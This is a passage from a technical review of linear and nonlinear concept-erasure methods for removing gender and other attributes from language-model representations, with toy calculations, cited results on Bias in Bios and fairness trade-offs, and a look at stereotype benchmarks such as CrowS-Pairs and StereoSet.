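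He and colleagues prove that when gender and occupation are correlated, men and women can't have the same average state both overall and within each occupation unless the occupation signal is lost. Suppose that 90% of men are engineers and 10% are nurses, with the proportions reversed for women. Suppose also that male and female engineers have the same average state, E, and male and female nurses have the same average state, N. Men then average 0.9E + 0.1N, and women 0.1E + 0.9N. These averages are equal only if E = N, and then a linear classifier can't separate engineers from nurses. The conflict resembles the one between demographic parity and equal opportunity, and a developer has to decide which kind of equality the task requires. He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalises the means within each task label, which they tested on image models.

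The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. After INLP had reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to chance, a small neural network still recovered gender from the GloVe vectors with 85% accuracy. Erasers designed for nonlinear classifiers exist, but *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes the guarantees of earlier ones as limited.

Even two linear classifiers in sequence can sometimes recover gender after its direction has been removed. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example in which women's states lie in the top-right and bottom-left quarters of a plane and men's lie in the other two. The averages can be equal, but a classifier with four classes can identify the quarter, and a second classifier can infer gender from its answer. In BERT's vectors for short biographies, a first classifier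 with four to eight classes was enough to recover gender almost perfectly after R-LACE. The researchers trained that classifier specifically to reveal gender, so an ordinary occupation classifier need not reveal as much. They also prove, under some assumptions, that the answers of a classifier with only two classes can't reveal more about gender than the edited states do.

Later layers can also rebuild the concept from other tokens. If a researcher edits only the last token of a mortgage application, attention in the next layer can copy information about race from the applicant's name. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) found that after LEACE removed a measure of spatial extent from the residual stream, one attention step was enough for a linear probe to read it almost as well as before. Editing every token at every layer makes this harder, but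 the nonlinear computations within each layer can still use any information the linear edit missed.

The theorem is about what a classifier can predict from hidden states, so it does not determine how the model will behave. Belrose and colleagues measured the effect on an occupation classifier separately and found that LEACE reduced the gap in true-positive rates between women and men but did not eliminate it.

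## What does removal leave behind, and what else does it take away?

Linear erasure leaves behind any differences between groups that do not show up in their average representations, and nonlinear classifiers can use those differences to identify the group. Erasure can also remove information that a task needs.

### Words that keep their old neighbours

The best-known early warning came from *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), which tested two sets of word vectors that other researchers had already "debiased". Bolukbasi and colleagues had produced one set by projecting out a gender direction. The other was a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender information in the last coordinate of each vector, so that users could drop that coordinate.

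Gonen and Goldberg tested two sets of debiased word vectors, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" before debiasing and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", and used a clustering algorithm to divide the debiased vectors into two groups without any labels. The groups matched the words' original leanings for 92.5% of the words in the first set of vectors and 85.6% in the second, compared with almost 100% before debiasing. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words also predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others, with 88.9% accuracy in the first set and 96.5% in the second.

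Projecting out one direction moves "nurse" away from "she", but it hardly changes the distance between "nurse" and "receptionist" or "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg argue that these links between implicitly gendered words are more likely to cause discrimination than links to pronouns. A CV classifier could learn to favour words typical of men's CVs even if no CV mentions gender.

The words in this test were extreme cases, such as "bra" and "breastfeeding" among the female-leaning words and "rookie" and "teammates" among the male-leaning ones. Any vectors that still capture meaning will place sports words near one another, so the clusters alone are not evidence of a harmful stereotype. But they do show that a word with no component along the gender direction can still be easy to identify as male- or female-leaning.

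### Recovering gender when the averages are equal

Suppose that after linear erasure, half the men score −1 along some direction and half score 1, while all the women score 0. Both groups average 0, which is all the LEACE theorem requires. But the squared score is 1 for every man and 0 for every woman, so a classifier that can use it identifies gender perfectly.

Kernel classifiers can do this. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two vectors. It gives the same result as expanding each vector into a longer list of features, such as the squares and products of its coordinates, and then taking the dot product. A straight boundary in the expanded space can be curved in the original one.

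Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, erased gender linearly from GloVe vectors and then trained several classifiers to recover it. A linear classifier was only 54% accurate, but classifiers with polynomial, Gaussian and Laplace kernels reached 93–98%, and a small neural network reached 97%.

LEACE also leaves behind gender information that a small neural network can recover. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) reports that after LEACE was applied to GloVe vectors, such a network could still tell male-leaning from female-leaning words with 96.3% accuracy. In BERT's vectors for short biographies, LEACE reduced the network's accuracy at identifying the person's gender from 99.4% to 98.6%.

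### How nonlinear erasers work and what they cost

Ravfogel, Vargas and their co-authors tried to extend linear erasure to curved boundaries. They expanded the vectors with a kernel, removed one direction from the expanded space, and trained a network to find ordinary vectors that matched the result. This worked fairly well against a classifier with exactly the same kernel, with a polynomial classifier's accuracy, for example, falling to 59% on average. But a polynomial classifier with different settings was still 98% accurate, and the small neural network was 97% accurate whichever kernel they used for erasure.

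Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, tries to make the groups' entire distributions match. It learns a projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions, and it minimises a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average k(man, man′) + average k(woman, woman′) − 2 × average k(man, woman)

Here k is the similarity of two projected vectors, exp(−distance² / 2σ²), and σ sets the scale. If men and women have the same distribution, people are as similar to members of the other group as to members of their own, and the result is zero. In the example with scores of −1, 0 and 1, setting σ to 1 gives 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35, so the measure detects a difference between the groups that their averages don't show.

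Projecting out more dimensions makes gender harder to recover, but it also removes other information. The table gives results for the biographies, using a version of LEOPARD that applies a form of LEACE first. Always guessing the more common gender would be 53.5% accurate.

| Edit | Dimensions kept | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for occupation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
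| LEACE | 767 | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| LEOPARD | 350 | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Two earlier nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, lowered occupation accuracy to 55.6% and 51.4%. The same two methods did much less damage on a set of tweets, where accuracy at predicting sentiment fell from 75.8% to 73.9%. They reduced a network's accuracy at identifying African American English in those tweets from 88.0% to 53.7%. Saillenfest and Lemberger used a version of the tweets in which dialect and sentiment were unrelated, whereas gender and occupation are correlated in the biographies. That may explain much of the contrast, though the two datasets differ in other ways.

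A method from October 2026 does considerably better on the biographies. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* describes an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a vector and then reconstruct it. The encoder turns the original vector x into an erased vector z. The decoder receives z together with the person's gender, c, and tries to reproduce x. Training minimises

(reconstruction error) + λ × (statistical dependence between z and c)

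where λ sets the strength of the erasure. Because the decoder already receives the gender label, z doesn't need to contain gender for the reconstruction to succeed. When a classifier could identify gender from z with only about 56% accuracy, another could still predict occupation with about 74% accuracy. At the same level of erasure, the strongest earlier method, Obliviator, retained about 61%, even though it had used occupation labels to decide what to preserve.

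The decoder can also steer the model's output. If it receives z with a different label, it produces a version of the vector for another group. The researchers used this to lower the average toxicity score of Qwen2.5-7B's text from 0.163 to 0.074, although the text also strayed further from the prompts.

The method's mathematical guarantee holds only if reconstruction is perfect and z is completely independent of gender. Training on finite data doesn't ensure either. The guarantee also requires that everything worth keeping be unrelated to gender, but in most real data occupation is related to gender.

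### An erasure that reverses the error gap

The toy model, in which 90% of the men are engineers and 90% of the women are nurses, shows what happens when this assumption fails. In this version, the gender and occupation coordinates each have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

A least-squares occupation classifier gives the occupation coordinate a weight of 0.66 and the gender coordinate a weight of 0.22. It correctly identifies 99.4% of male engineers and 89.9% of female engineers. The rate is lower for women because the classifier treats being a woman as weak evidence against being an engineer.

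To fix this, a researcher projects out the difference in means, which is again the tilted direction (2, 1.6). As before, male engineers then average 0.16 in the remaining dimension and female engineers 1.41, while male nurses average −1.41 and female nurses −0.16. The best cut-off between the occupations is 0, and the shares of engineers above it are

men: Φ(0.156 / 0.5) = 62.3%

women: Φ(1.406 / 0.5) = 99.8%

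where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The gap between male and female engineers has reversed and is now about four times as large.

| Classifier | Male engineers identified | Female engineers identified | Overall accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before erasure | 99.4% | 89.9% | 98.5% |
| After removing the tilted direction, (2, 1.6) | 62.3% | 99.8% | 66.0% |
| After removing the true gender axis, (1, 0) | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

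The erasure made the group averages equal, as the theorem guarantees. Men now average 0.9 × 0.156 − 0.1 × 1.406 = 0, and women also average 0. But 90% of the men are engineers, so the men's average can only be zero if male engineers lie close to zero, where noise easily pushes them across the cut-off. Female engineers are rare enough among women to remain far above it. Equal group averages therefore do not imply equal error rates.

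The decisions have improved by another definition of fairness, demographic parity. Before the erasure, the classifier labelled about 90% of men and 10% of women as engineers. Afterwards, it labelled 56% of men and 44% of women as engineers, a much smaller gap.

Removing the true gender axis, which the researcher could find with balanced data, equalizes true-positive rates and reduces accuracy very little. But a classifier can still guess gender correctly 88% of the time from the remaining occupation coordinate. The erasure therefore fails to hide gender, though this is harmless if the aim is to treat equally qualified men and women alike.

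### When a fair classifier becomes unfair

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that erasure based on a probe can have a similar effect even under very favourable conditions. They assume that gender and occupation have separate coordinates and that the gender coordinate alone identifies gender perfectly, so a probe would gain no accuracy by using occupation.

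A probe trained to predict gender may also use occupation, even when gender features alone would classify every example correctly. A maximum-margin classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If occupation happens to match gender in those examples, tilting the boundary to use occupation as well widens the margin. INLP, which projects out the probe's weights, then deletes this tilted direction and leaves a mix of the gender and occupation coordinates.

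The same thing happens in the toy model with a least-squares probe. A fair classifier that uses only the occupation coordinate identifies 97.7% of engineers of either gender. After one round of INLP, it identifies 89.9% of the men and 99.4% of the women. The averages are still unequal, so INLP runs a second round, which deletes the only remaining dimension and leaves the classifier no better than guessing.

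Kumar and colleagues observed this collapse in real text models. They trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the unwanted concept, so the concept could not help predict the label, and then applied INLP. One task was to detect whether a tweet mentions another user, with the author's gender as the unwanted concept, and another was to predict a tweet's sentiment, with race as the concept. Whenever the concept and the task were correlated in the data used for erasure, accuracy eventually fell below 60%. Stronger correlations generally made it fall faster.

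Stopping INLP early can leave a classifier more sensitive to the concept than it was before removal began. In a synthetic task, the concept matched the correct answer in 80% of examples. When the researchers stopped INLP as accuracy began to drop, adding or removing the concept in the text changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, whereas the same edits had hardly changed the original classifier's prediction.

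These results also undermine a popular test of whether a model relies on a concept. Some researchers erase the concept and treat a drop in accuracy as evidence that the model relied on it. But Kumar and colleagues' classifiers lost accuracy even though they had not relied on the erased concept.

As a check, they propose a spuriousness score, which compares a classifier's accuracy on people who break the correlation, here female engineers and male nurses, with that of a clean classifier:

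score = |1 − (accuracy on these people) / (a clean classifier's accuracy on them)|

This check would miss the problem in the toy model. Projecting out the tilted direction lowers the score from 0.08 to 0.02, which looks like an improvement, because the people harmed by the projection are the male engineers and female nurses. A developer should therefore compare error rates for all four combinations of gender and occupation.

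Kumar and colleagues' proofs cover INLP and adversarial training, in which a network is trained to keep a probe from detecting a concept. LEACE avoids the particular failure shown in those proofs by removing the difference in means, but in the toy model that direction is also tilted.

### Protecting the information a task needs

One response is to use an eraser that preserves the representations' covariance with a task label, such as Holstege and colleagues' SPLICE. They tested it on biographies, where the task was to recognise professors. When 90% of the men in the data were professors and 90% of the women were not, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared size of the task covariance, while SPLICE kept all of it by design.

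In the toy model, LEACE keeps about 5% of the squared task covariance and SPLICE keeps 100%, but keeping the covariance is not the same as keeping the information. SPLICE keeps the covariance by stretching the one remaining dimension, which moves the average female engineer from (−1, 1) to (4, 5) and the average male engineer from (1, 1) to (0.44, 0.56). The stretching also increases the standard deviation of the noise from 0.5 to about 2.3. A new classifier still identifies 62.3% of male engineers and 99.8% of female engineers.

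This follows from their theorem about linear classifiers retrained without a penalty on large weights. Such a penalty discourages classifiers from using small signals, which need large weights, so stretching those signals can help. With a penalty, SPLICE was more accurate than LEACE on the professor task, and its advantage grew with the correlation but disappeared as the researchers weakened the penalty.

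Holstege and colleagues compared the erasers without retraining by editing the last layer of Llama models. They measured how a profession's stereotype, as with "plumber", and its actual grammatical gender, as with "waitress", affected the odds of "he" over "she" after the profession. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. In Llama 2 7B, both LEACE and SPLICE lowered the ratio for stereotypes from 3.6 to about 0.8. LEACE also lowered the ratio for actual gender, from 15.7 to 12.1, but SPLICE raised it to 24.3. SPLICE therefore amplified the knowledge it was supposed to preserve, much as it stretches the remaining dimension in the toy model. When the researchers applied SPLICE to the last nine layers, the ratio for actual gender reached 78.

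Correlations as strong as 90% are also unusual. On the full set of biographies, with 28 professions and their natural gender balance, retrained classifiers were about 81.6% accurate with or without linear erasure. The choice between LEACE and SPLICE made no detectable difference.

### How much can perfect erasure keep?

Better methods cannot remove every trade-off. If a representation contains no information about gender, linear or otherwise, any classifier that uses only that representation must label the same share, q, of men and women as engineers. In the toy population, 90% of men and 10% of women are engineers, so the classifier mislabels at least 90% − q of the men and at least q − 10% of the women. These two error rates add up to at least 80%. Because the groups are equally large, the overall error rate is at least 40%, and accuracy cannot exceed 60%. Linear erasure allowed 66% accuracy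 only because it left some information about gender behind.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a more general limit. It measures information in bits and assumes a finite set of possible representations, each of which belongs to only one group. If X is the original representation, A the group and Z the erased version, then perfect erasure implies

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The left side is the information that Z keeps about X, and the right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once the group is known. An eraser can therefore keep at most the information that distinguishes members of the same group from one another.

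Without noise, the toy population contains only four kinds of people, and identifying someone's kind takes 1.47 bits on average. One of those bits is gender, so an eraser that removes gender can keep at most 0.47. The paper shows that an eraser can reach this limit if the groups have the same probabilities in a different order, as they do here. Of the men, 90% are engineers and 10% are nurses, and the percentages are reversed for the women. The paper's method gives the same code to representations that are equally probable within their respective groups.

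That means giving male engineers and female nurses one code, and male nurses and female engineers the other. These codes contain no information about gender and keep as many bits as possible. But they show only whether people have the typical job for their gender, so a classifier can predict occupation no better than chance. An eraser that assigns some codes at random can keep the same number of bits and allow 60% accuracy. The limit therefore describes how much information can survive, but not whether a task needs that information.

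The same problem affects the guarantee for the autoencoder. This code would be independent of gender, and the decoder could reconstruct occupation perfectly from the code and the person's gender. Both conditions of the guarantee would hold, even though occupation could not be predicted from the code alone. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* acknowledges that its independence assumption is idealised, and reports a simulation in which small violations cause only small losses. The violation is large in the toy population but much smaller in the biographies, which helps explain how the autoencoder could hide gender almost completely and still keep most of the information about occupation.

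## Does a debiased representation make a trained classifier fairer?

Even when a linear probe cannot detect gender in a representation, a classifier trained on it for another purpose may make mistakes about women and men at different rates. Researchers have tested this mostly by predicting people's occupations from short biographies.

### The Bias in Bios test

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 English biographies from a public archive of web pages. Each one opened with a sentence such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse." The researchers deleted that sentence and trained classifiers to work out from the rest of the text which of 28 occupations it had named. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. For every occupation y, they then calculated

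gap = P(classifier answers y | woman, y) − P(classifier answers y | man, y)

This is the equal-opportunity standard, applied 28 times.

A gap in true-positive rates between genders is most harmful where one gender is already rare. Suppose that 20 of 100 surgeons are women, and that a recruiter's classifier correctly identifies 50% of the female surgeons and 75% of the male ones. It finds 10 women and 60 men, so women make up 20% of the surgeons but only 14% of those it finds. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the rarer gender's share shrinks in this way whenever that gender has the lower true-positive rate.

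For their classifiers, the correlation across occupations between the share of women and the gap in women's favour was 0.82 to 0.86, depending on the type of classifier. Deleting first names and gendered pronouns from the biographies made the gaps smaller, but the correlation was still 0.71 to 0.74, so other words in the text were acting as proxies for gender.

Later studies usually combine the 28 gaps into one number by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. A result of 0.09 can mean a gap of 9 percentage points in every occupation, or a gap of 50 points in one occupation and none in the other 27.

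### What erasure did to the gap

The table shows how three linear erasers affected this number when researchers applied them to BERT's vectors for the biographies. The starting points differ between experiments, so the change within each row is more informative than a comparison of final values. A classifier that always answered "professor", the most common occupation, would be about 30% accurate.

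| Edit | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| INLP, 300 rounds | 0.184 | 0.095 | 80.9% | 75.2% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 0.145 | 0.099 | 79.1% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE, one direction | 0.145 | 0.109 | 79.1% | 78.9% |
| R-LACE, one direction, BERT already fine-tuned on the task | 0.123 | 0.117 | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| LEACE | 0.198 | 0.084 | 79.3% | 77.3% |
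| LEACE, occupation classifier refitted | 0.198 | 0.158 | 79.3% | 78.1% |

The two LEACE rows suggest that much of the reduction in the gap depends on not retraining the classifier. According to *LEACE*, erasure cut the gap by 58% and lowered the gap's correlation with the share of women in an occupation from 0.867 to 0.392. These figures apparently come from a classifier trained on the original vectors and not refitted after erasure. Refitting it on the erased vectors raised accuracy by less than a point and shrank the reduction in the gap to 20%.

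A refitted classifier can put more weight on whatever still helps predict occupation, including the differences between men and women in the same job that LEACE does not remove. A developer who trains a new classifier on erased vectors should therefore expect a result closer to the 20%.

INLP halved the gap even though the classifier was trained on the edited vectors. It removed far more information, and accuracy fell by nearly six points. It also trained each gender probe on biographies from one randomly chosen occupation, such as nursing. This targets differences between men and women in the same job, which the true-positive gap depends on. The experiment does not separate the effect of using single-occupation probes from the effect of running so many rounds.

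A more controlled test of INLP used a classifier that predicted whether tweets in African American English and standard American English were happy or sad. When each dialect supplied half of the happy tweets, INLP lowered the gap in true-positive rates between the dialects only from 0.19 to 0.16, and accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15 and accuracy from 84% to 67%. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from using dialect to predict mood, which alone would have been right 80% of the time if the test tweets were equally unbalanced.

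Training a classifier to hide gender from an adversary did not make it fairer. The fine-tuned BERT had a gap of 0.123 without an adversary and 0.124 to 0.128 with one. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance at identifying gender, but a newly trained probe could still identify it with 99% accuracy.

### Do bias scores predict unfair classifiers?

The developers of a pre-trained model cannot test every system that others will build on it, so an intrinsic bias score would be valuable if it predicted how unfair those systems would be. Several studies from 2020 to 2023 looked for such a link in word vectors and in models that are small by current standards, and most found it weak or unreliable.

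Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained hundreds of systems on word2vec and fastText vectors. Some systems matched English pronouns to the people they refer to, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish. The researchers made some vectors more stereotyped and others less, either by dropping up to 5% of the training text or by moving words such as "she" and "analyst" closer together or further apart. They then compared the vectors' scores on the Word Embedding Association Test with differences between groups in the systems' precision and recall.

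The vectors' bias scores had no consistent relationship with classifier fairness across tasks, languages and types of vector. The clearest positive correlation was in the pronoun task with word2vec, where the bias test and the task used many of the same occupation words. With fastText, the correlation disappeared. For English hate speech, when the researchers edited finished vectors, recall became fairer as the bias score improved. When they changed the training text instead, recall became less fair as the score improved. The choice of vectors could also reverse the starting bias. Before any changes, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

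Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues chose not to project out a gender direction in these experiments because they expected it to change the bias score but not the systems' behaviour. Gonen and Goldberg had shown that words keep their old neighbours after such a projection.

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, looked for correlations between the two kinds of metric across 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They found few significant positive ones. For example, models' preference for stereotyped sentences correlated with stereotyping in the text they generated at −0.32 for gender and −0.18 for race.

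Part of the problem was that the measures captured different things. One intrinsic test, which compared groups' vectors with pleasant and unpleasant words, had a correlation of 0.21 with gender differences in the toxicity of generated text. The correlation rose to 0.91 when Cao and colleagues replaced those words with toxic and non-toxic ones, but only 12 of the models were suitable for generating text. The same change gave much weaker correlations with toxicity classifiers (0.04 and 0.17), so an intrinsic measure that is well matched to one purpose may be uninformative for another.

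A correlation between models also does not show what happens when someone debiases a particular model. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) tested this directly in *Debiasing isn't enough!* by making three debiased versions of each of seven models from the BERT family. The first method trained the hidden states of other words to be at right angles to those of gendered words. The second continued training on text with the genders swapped, and the third randomly switched off more of the network during further training.

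The debiased models generally scored better on three intrinsic measures. After fine-tuning, bias fell on a test of sentence similarity but generally rose on Bias in Bios and on a test of whether one sentence implies another. Across the 28 models, the rank correlations between the intrinsic scores and the gap on Bias in Bios were −0.02, −0.17 and −0.20, none of them significant.

### How training restores the correlation

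The toy model of engineers and nurses shows why a debiased starting point may not last. Suppose that debiasing leaves an occupation classifier with no weight on the gender coordinate and a weight of 0.5 on the occupation coordinate, which is the best weight if it uses occupation alone. Training then changes the gender weight in proportion to

average of (prediction error × gender coordinate)

In data where 90% of men are engineers and 90% of women are nurses, and the noise has variance 1, this average is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Because the average is positive, the gender weight grows until it reaches 0.24, the same value it would have reached without debiasing. In balanced data, the average is zero and the weight stays at zero.

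A classifier can learn to rely on gender only if gender is still available to it. A developer can freeze the language model and keep removing the gender direction from its representations before they reach a linear classifier. But fine-tuning usually updates the language model as well, and its layers can then learn to compute gender again from words in the biography, because doing so reduces the training error.

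Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found strong evidence that the fine-tuning data affects a classifier's bias more than the pre-trained model does. They projected a gender subspace out of the word vectors of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, at various strengths, which reduced the model's tendency to link occupations with "he" or "she". They then fine-tuned the model on the biographies without pronouns. The classifier's gender gaps hardly changed. It was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon if the surgeon was male, and even an edit 50 times the normal strength left the pattern of gaps across occupations almost the same (a correlation of 0.96).

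The test may have exaggerated how much bias the projection removed. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) point out that the projection alters the vectors for words like "he" and "she", whose probabilities the test compares. The score can therefore improve without much change in how the model represents "surgeon". In their tests on BERT-large, the projection improved the pronoun score but worsened a score based on cosine similarity, while another method did the reverse. If a method only hides bias from one test, it will do little to make a classifier trained on the representation fairer. They also found that no method, used alone, consistently changed bias in the final classifier.

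That objection does not apply to another of Steed and colleagues' comparisons, in which they trained the same network from random weights so that it could not have inherited stereotypes from earlier training. This network was less accurate than the pre-trained model (80.4% against 86.3%), but the correlation between the two models' gaps was 0.93. Most of the pattern must therefore come from the biographies. A regression also supported this conclusion. A 10% rise in the share of women's biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in women's true-positive rate relative to men's. Reducing the model's original association by about as much as debiasing did for nurses went with a change of only 0.5%, in the opposite direction from what inherited bias would predict.

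Steed and colleagues balanced the biographies by discarding some from the more common gender in each occupation. This works in the toy model, but in their experiment the gaps hardly changed (they had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones). Even with equal numbers of male and female surgeons, the women's biographies may mention different specialities or achievements, and a classifier may still score them as less typical of surgeons. In some cases, simple changes to the task data had more effect when the network had no pre-training, so pre-training plays some part in preserving the gaps.

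Kaneko and colleagues tried to observe the relearning by measuring bias after every 500 steps of fine-tuning. Bias rose in both the original and the debiased models. Some rise is unavoidable because a classifier that has learned nothing makes the same guesses about everyone. The comparison between the two kinds of model is more informative, and some debiased models were more biased than the originals even early in fine-tuning.

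### When debiasing carries over

Some evidence is positive. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) found that bias mitigation could survive later fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the model to reduce bias before adapting it to the final task. Kaneko and colleagues object that this evidence comes from one model and two datasets.

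Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, suggest that poor test data may have hidden a real correlation. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT to detect toxic comments and measured fairness by gender, race and religion. Their original test set contained different numbers and kinds of comments about each group, so they made a balanced one by rewriting comments about one group to refer to another.

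Higher bias scores on CrowS-Pairs, a test that compares stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones, were consistently correlated with larger gaps between groups on the balanced set, though not on the original set. But a second intrinsic measure was consistently negatively correlated with the gaps, and results for a third were mixed. Each correlation also rests on very few data points, because there were three models and three group traits.

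In Elsafoury and colleagues' own interventions, projecting out a bias subspace before fine-tuning mostly failed to improve fairness for the group in question. Fine-tuning on comments rewritten to mention each group in the same contexts worked much better. For religion in RoBERTa, the gap in true-positive rates was 0.16 originally, 0.10 after the projection and 0.003 after training on the rewritten comments, while the classifier became slightly better at ranking toxic comments above non-toxic ones. However, RoBERTa's racial gap rose from 0.011 to 0.038 after the same kind of training. The test comments came from the same kind of rewriting as the training comments, which may have made the method look more effective than it is.

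Applying the projection after fine-tuning brought many gaps close to zero, but the classifiers then did little better than guessing, so the small gaps are not evidence of fairness.

The most favourable results come from more recent models. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) worked with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3 Mini. They trained each model instead of erasing gender, so that it gave "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" The training lowered the probability of the stereotyped answer, raised that of the other answer, and penalised the squared difference between the two. Another penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour on neutral prompts. The difference between the two probabilities fell by 85% to 93%.

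Arzaghi and colleagues then used the models to predict employment, income above $50,000 and credit risk from census and bank records rewritten as text. In one version, they trained a logistic regression on the frozen model's vectors, and in another, they fine-tuned the model itself. The table gives the fine-tuned models' results on the income data. The first measure is the difference in how often the model predicts a high income for men and for women, and the second reflects differences in error rates.

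| Model | Difference in positive predictions, before | After | Equalised-odds gap, before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.308 | 0.303 | 0.300 | 0.280 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.313 | 0.303 | 0.315 | 0.280 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.342 | 0.331 | 0.399 | 0.362 |

The improvements are real but small compared with the change in the stereotype score. The difference in positive predictions and the equalised-odds gap each improved in eight of the nine combinations of fine-tuned model and dataset (p = 0.019, in a test that counts improvements but ignores their size). The exception was Llama on the credit data, where the difference in positive predictions rose from 0.050 to 0.118 and the equalised-odds gap from 0.130 to 0.240. A third measure, the difference in accuracy between men and women, improved in seven of the nine combinations, which was not significant (p = 0.089). The comparison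 also lacks a placebo, such as a model given the same amount of training on unrelated questions.

Changing the model and the task data together had a larger effect. Arzaghi and colleagues added copies of the training records with the gender reversed. On the employment data with frozen vectors, this alone left a difference in positive predictions of 0.061 to 0.080. Using the debiased models as well reduced the difference to between 0.014 and 0.016 without lowering accuracy, so the debiased representation helped beyond what the added records did alone. The reversed records weaken the link between gender and employment in the task data, which makes the classifier less likely to relearn it.

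### Deleting irrelevant features by hand

A harder problem arises when the training data contains no exceptions to the stereotype. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) created this situation in *Sparse Feature Circuits* by training a linear classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only Bias in Bios biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier's inputs were the hidden states of Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

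Erasing gender with labels from this data would be useless. The difference in means between men and women is also the difference between professors and nurses, so LEACE would remove all the linear information about occupation. Marks and colleagues' method, SHIFT, replaces the gender labels with human judgement:

1. Estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature in the model affects the classifier's answer.
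2. Have a person read the texts that activate each influential feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. If desired, retrain the classifier on the same biographies with those features still switched off.

The researchers examined 67 features and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote female-associated words. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Before the researchers deleted the 55 features, the classifier identified the profession correctly 62% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time, so it had mostly learned gender. After the deletion, it was 88.5% accurate for profession and close to chance for gender. Retraining raised its accuracy for profession to 93%, about the same as for a classifier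 trained on balanced data. The lowest accuracy among the four groups rose from 24% to 89%.

Retraining helped here, but after LEACE it brought back most of the gap. One likely reason is that professors and nurses write about very different things. Even without the gender features, the classifier could use information about research, teaching and patients, so it had less reason to rely on subtler proxies for gender. The language model was also frozen, so retraining could not rebuild the deleted features.

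The features were also unusually easy to judge, because names and pronouns directly indicate gender and have no bearing on whether someone is a nurse. In hiring, a feature that responds to a career break or a particular college may be both relevant information and a demographic proxy, so a person could not simply classify it as one or the other. SHIFT also requires the autoencoder to have a recognisable feature to delete, and Tripathy and Buckmann could not find one for race.

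## Do better scores on stereotype tests show that bias has fallen?

Most recent studies that edit a language model's hidden states report scores on ready-made tests of stereotyping, usually CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet or BBQ, instead of training a classifier. A score can improve because the model relies less on stereotypes, but also because it has become worse at language or has stopped answering. Whether a researcher can tell which of these happened depends largely on the answers that the test allows.

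### CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet

*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences written by American crowdworkers, covering nine kinds of bias such as race, age and disability. In each pair, one sentence is about a historically disadvantaged group in the United States, the other is about an advantaged group, and only the words that identify the group differ. A pair could be "Women are terrible drivers" and "Men are terrible drivers". The stereotype rate is the share of pairs for which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

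*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) points out that the pairs focus on American biases and that short, isolated sentences can't capture bias that depends on context. The test also doesn't check whether the model still works, so a model that assigned probabilities at random would score about 50%, the ideal result.

Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, added a third option for this purpose. Their test covers gender, profession, race and religion. One item is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", and the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). The stereotype score, SS, is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype. The language modelling score, LMS, is the percentage on which it prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one. A combined score, ICAT, rewards a model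 for doing well on both:

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

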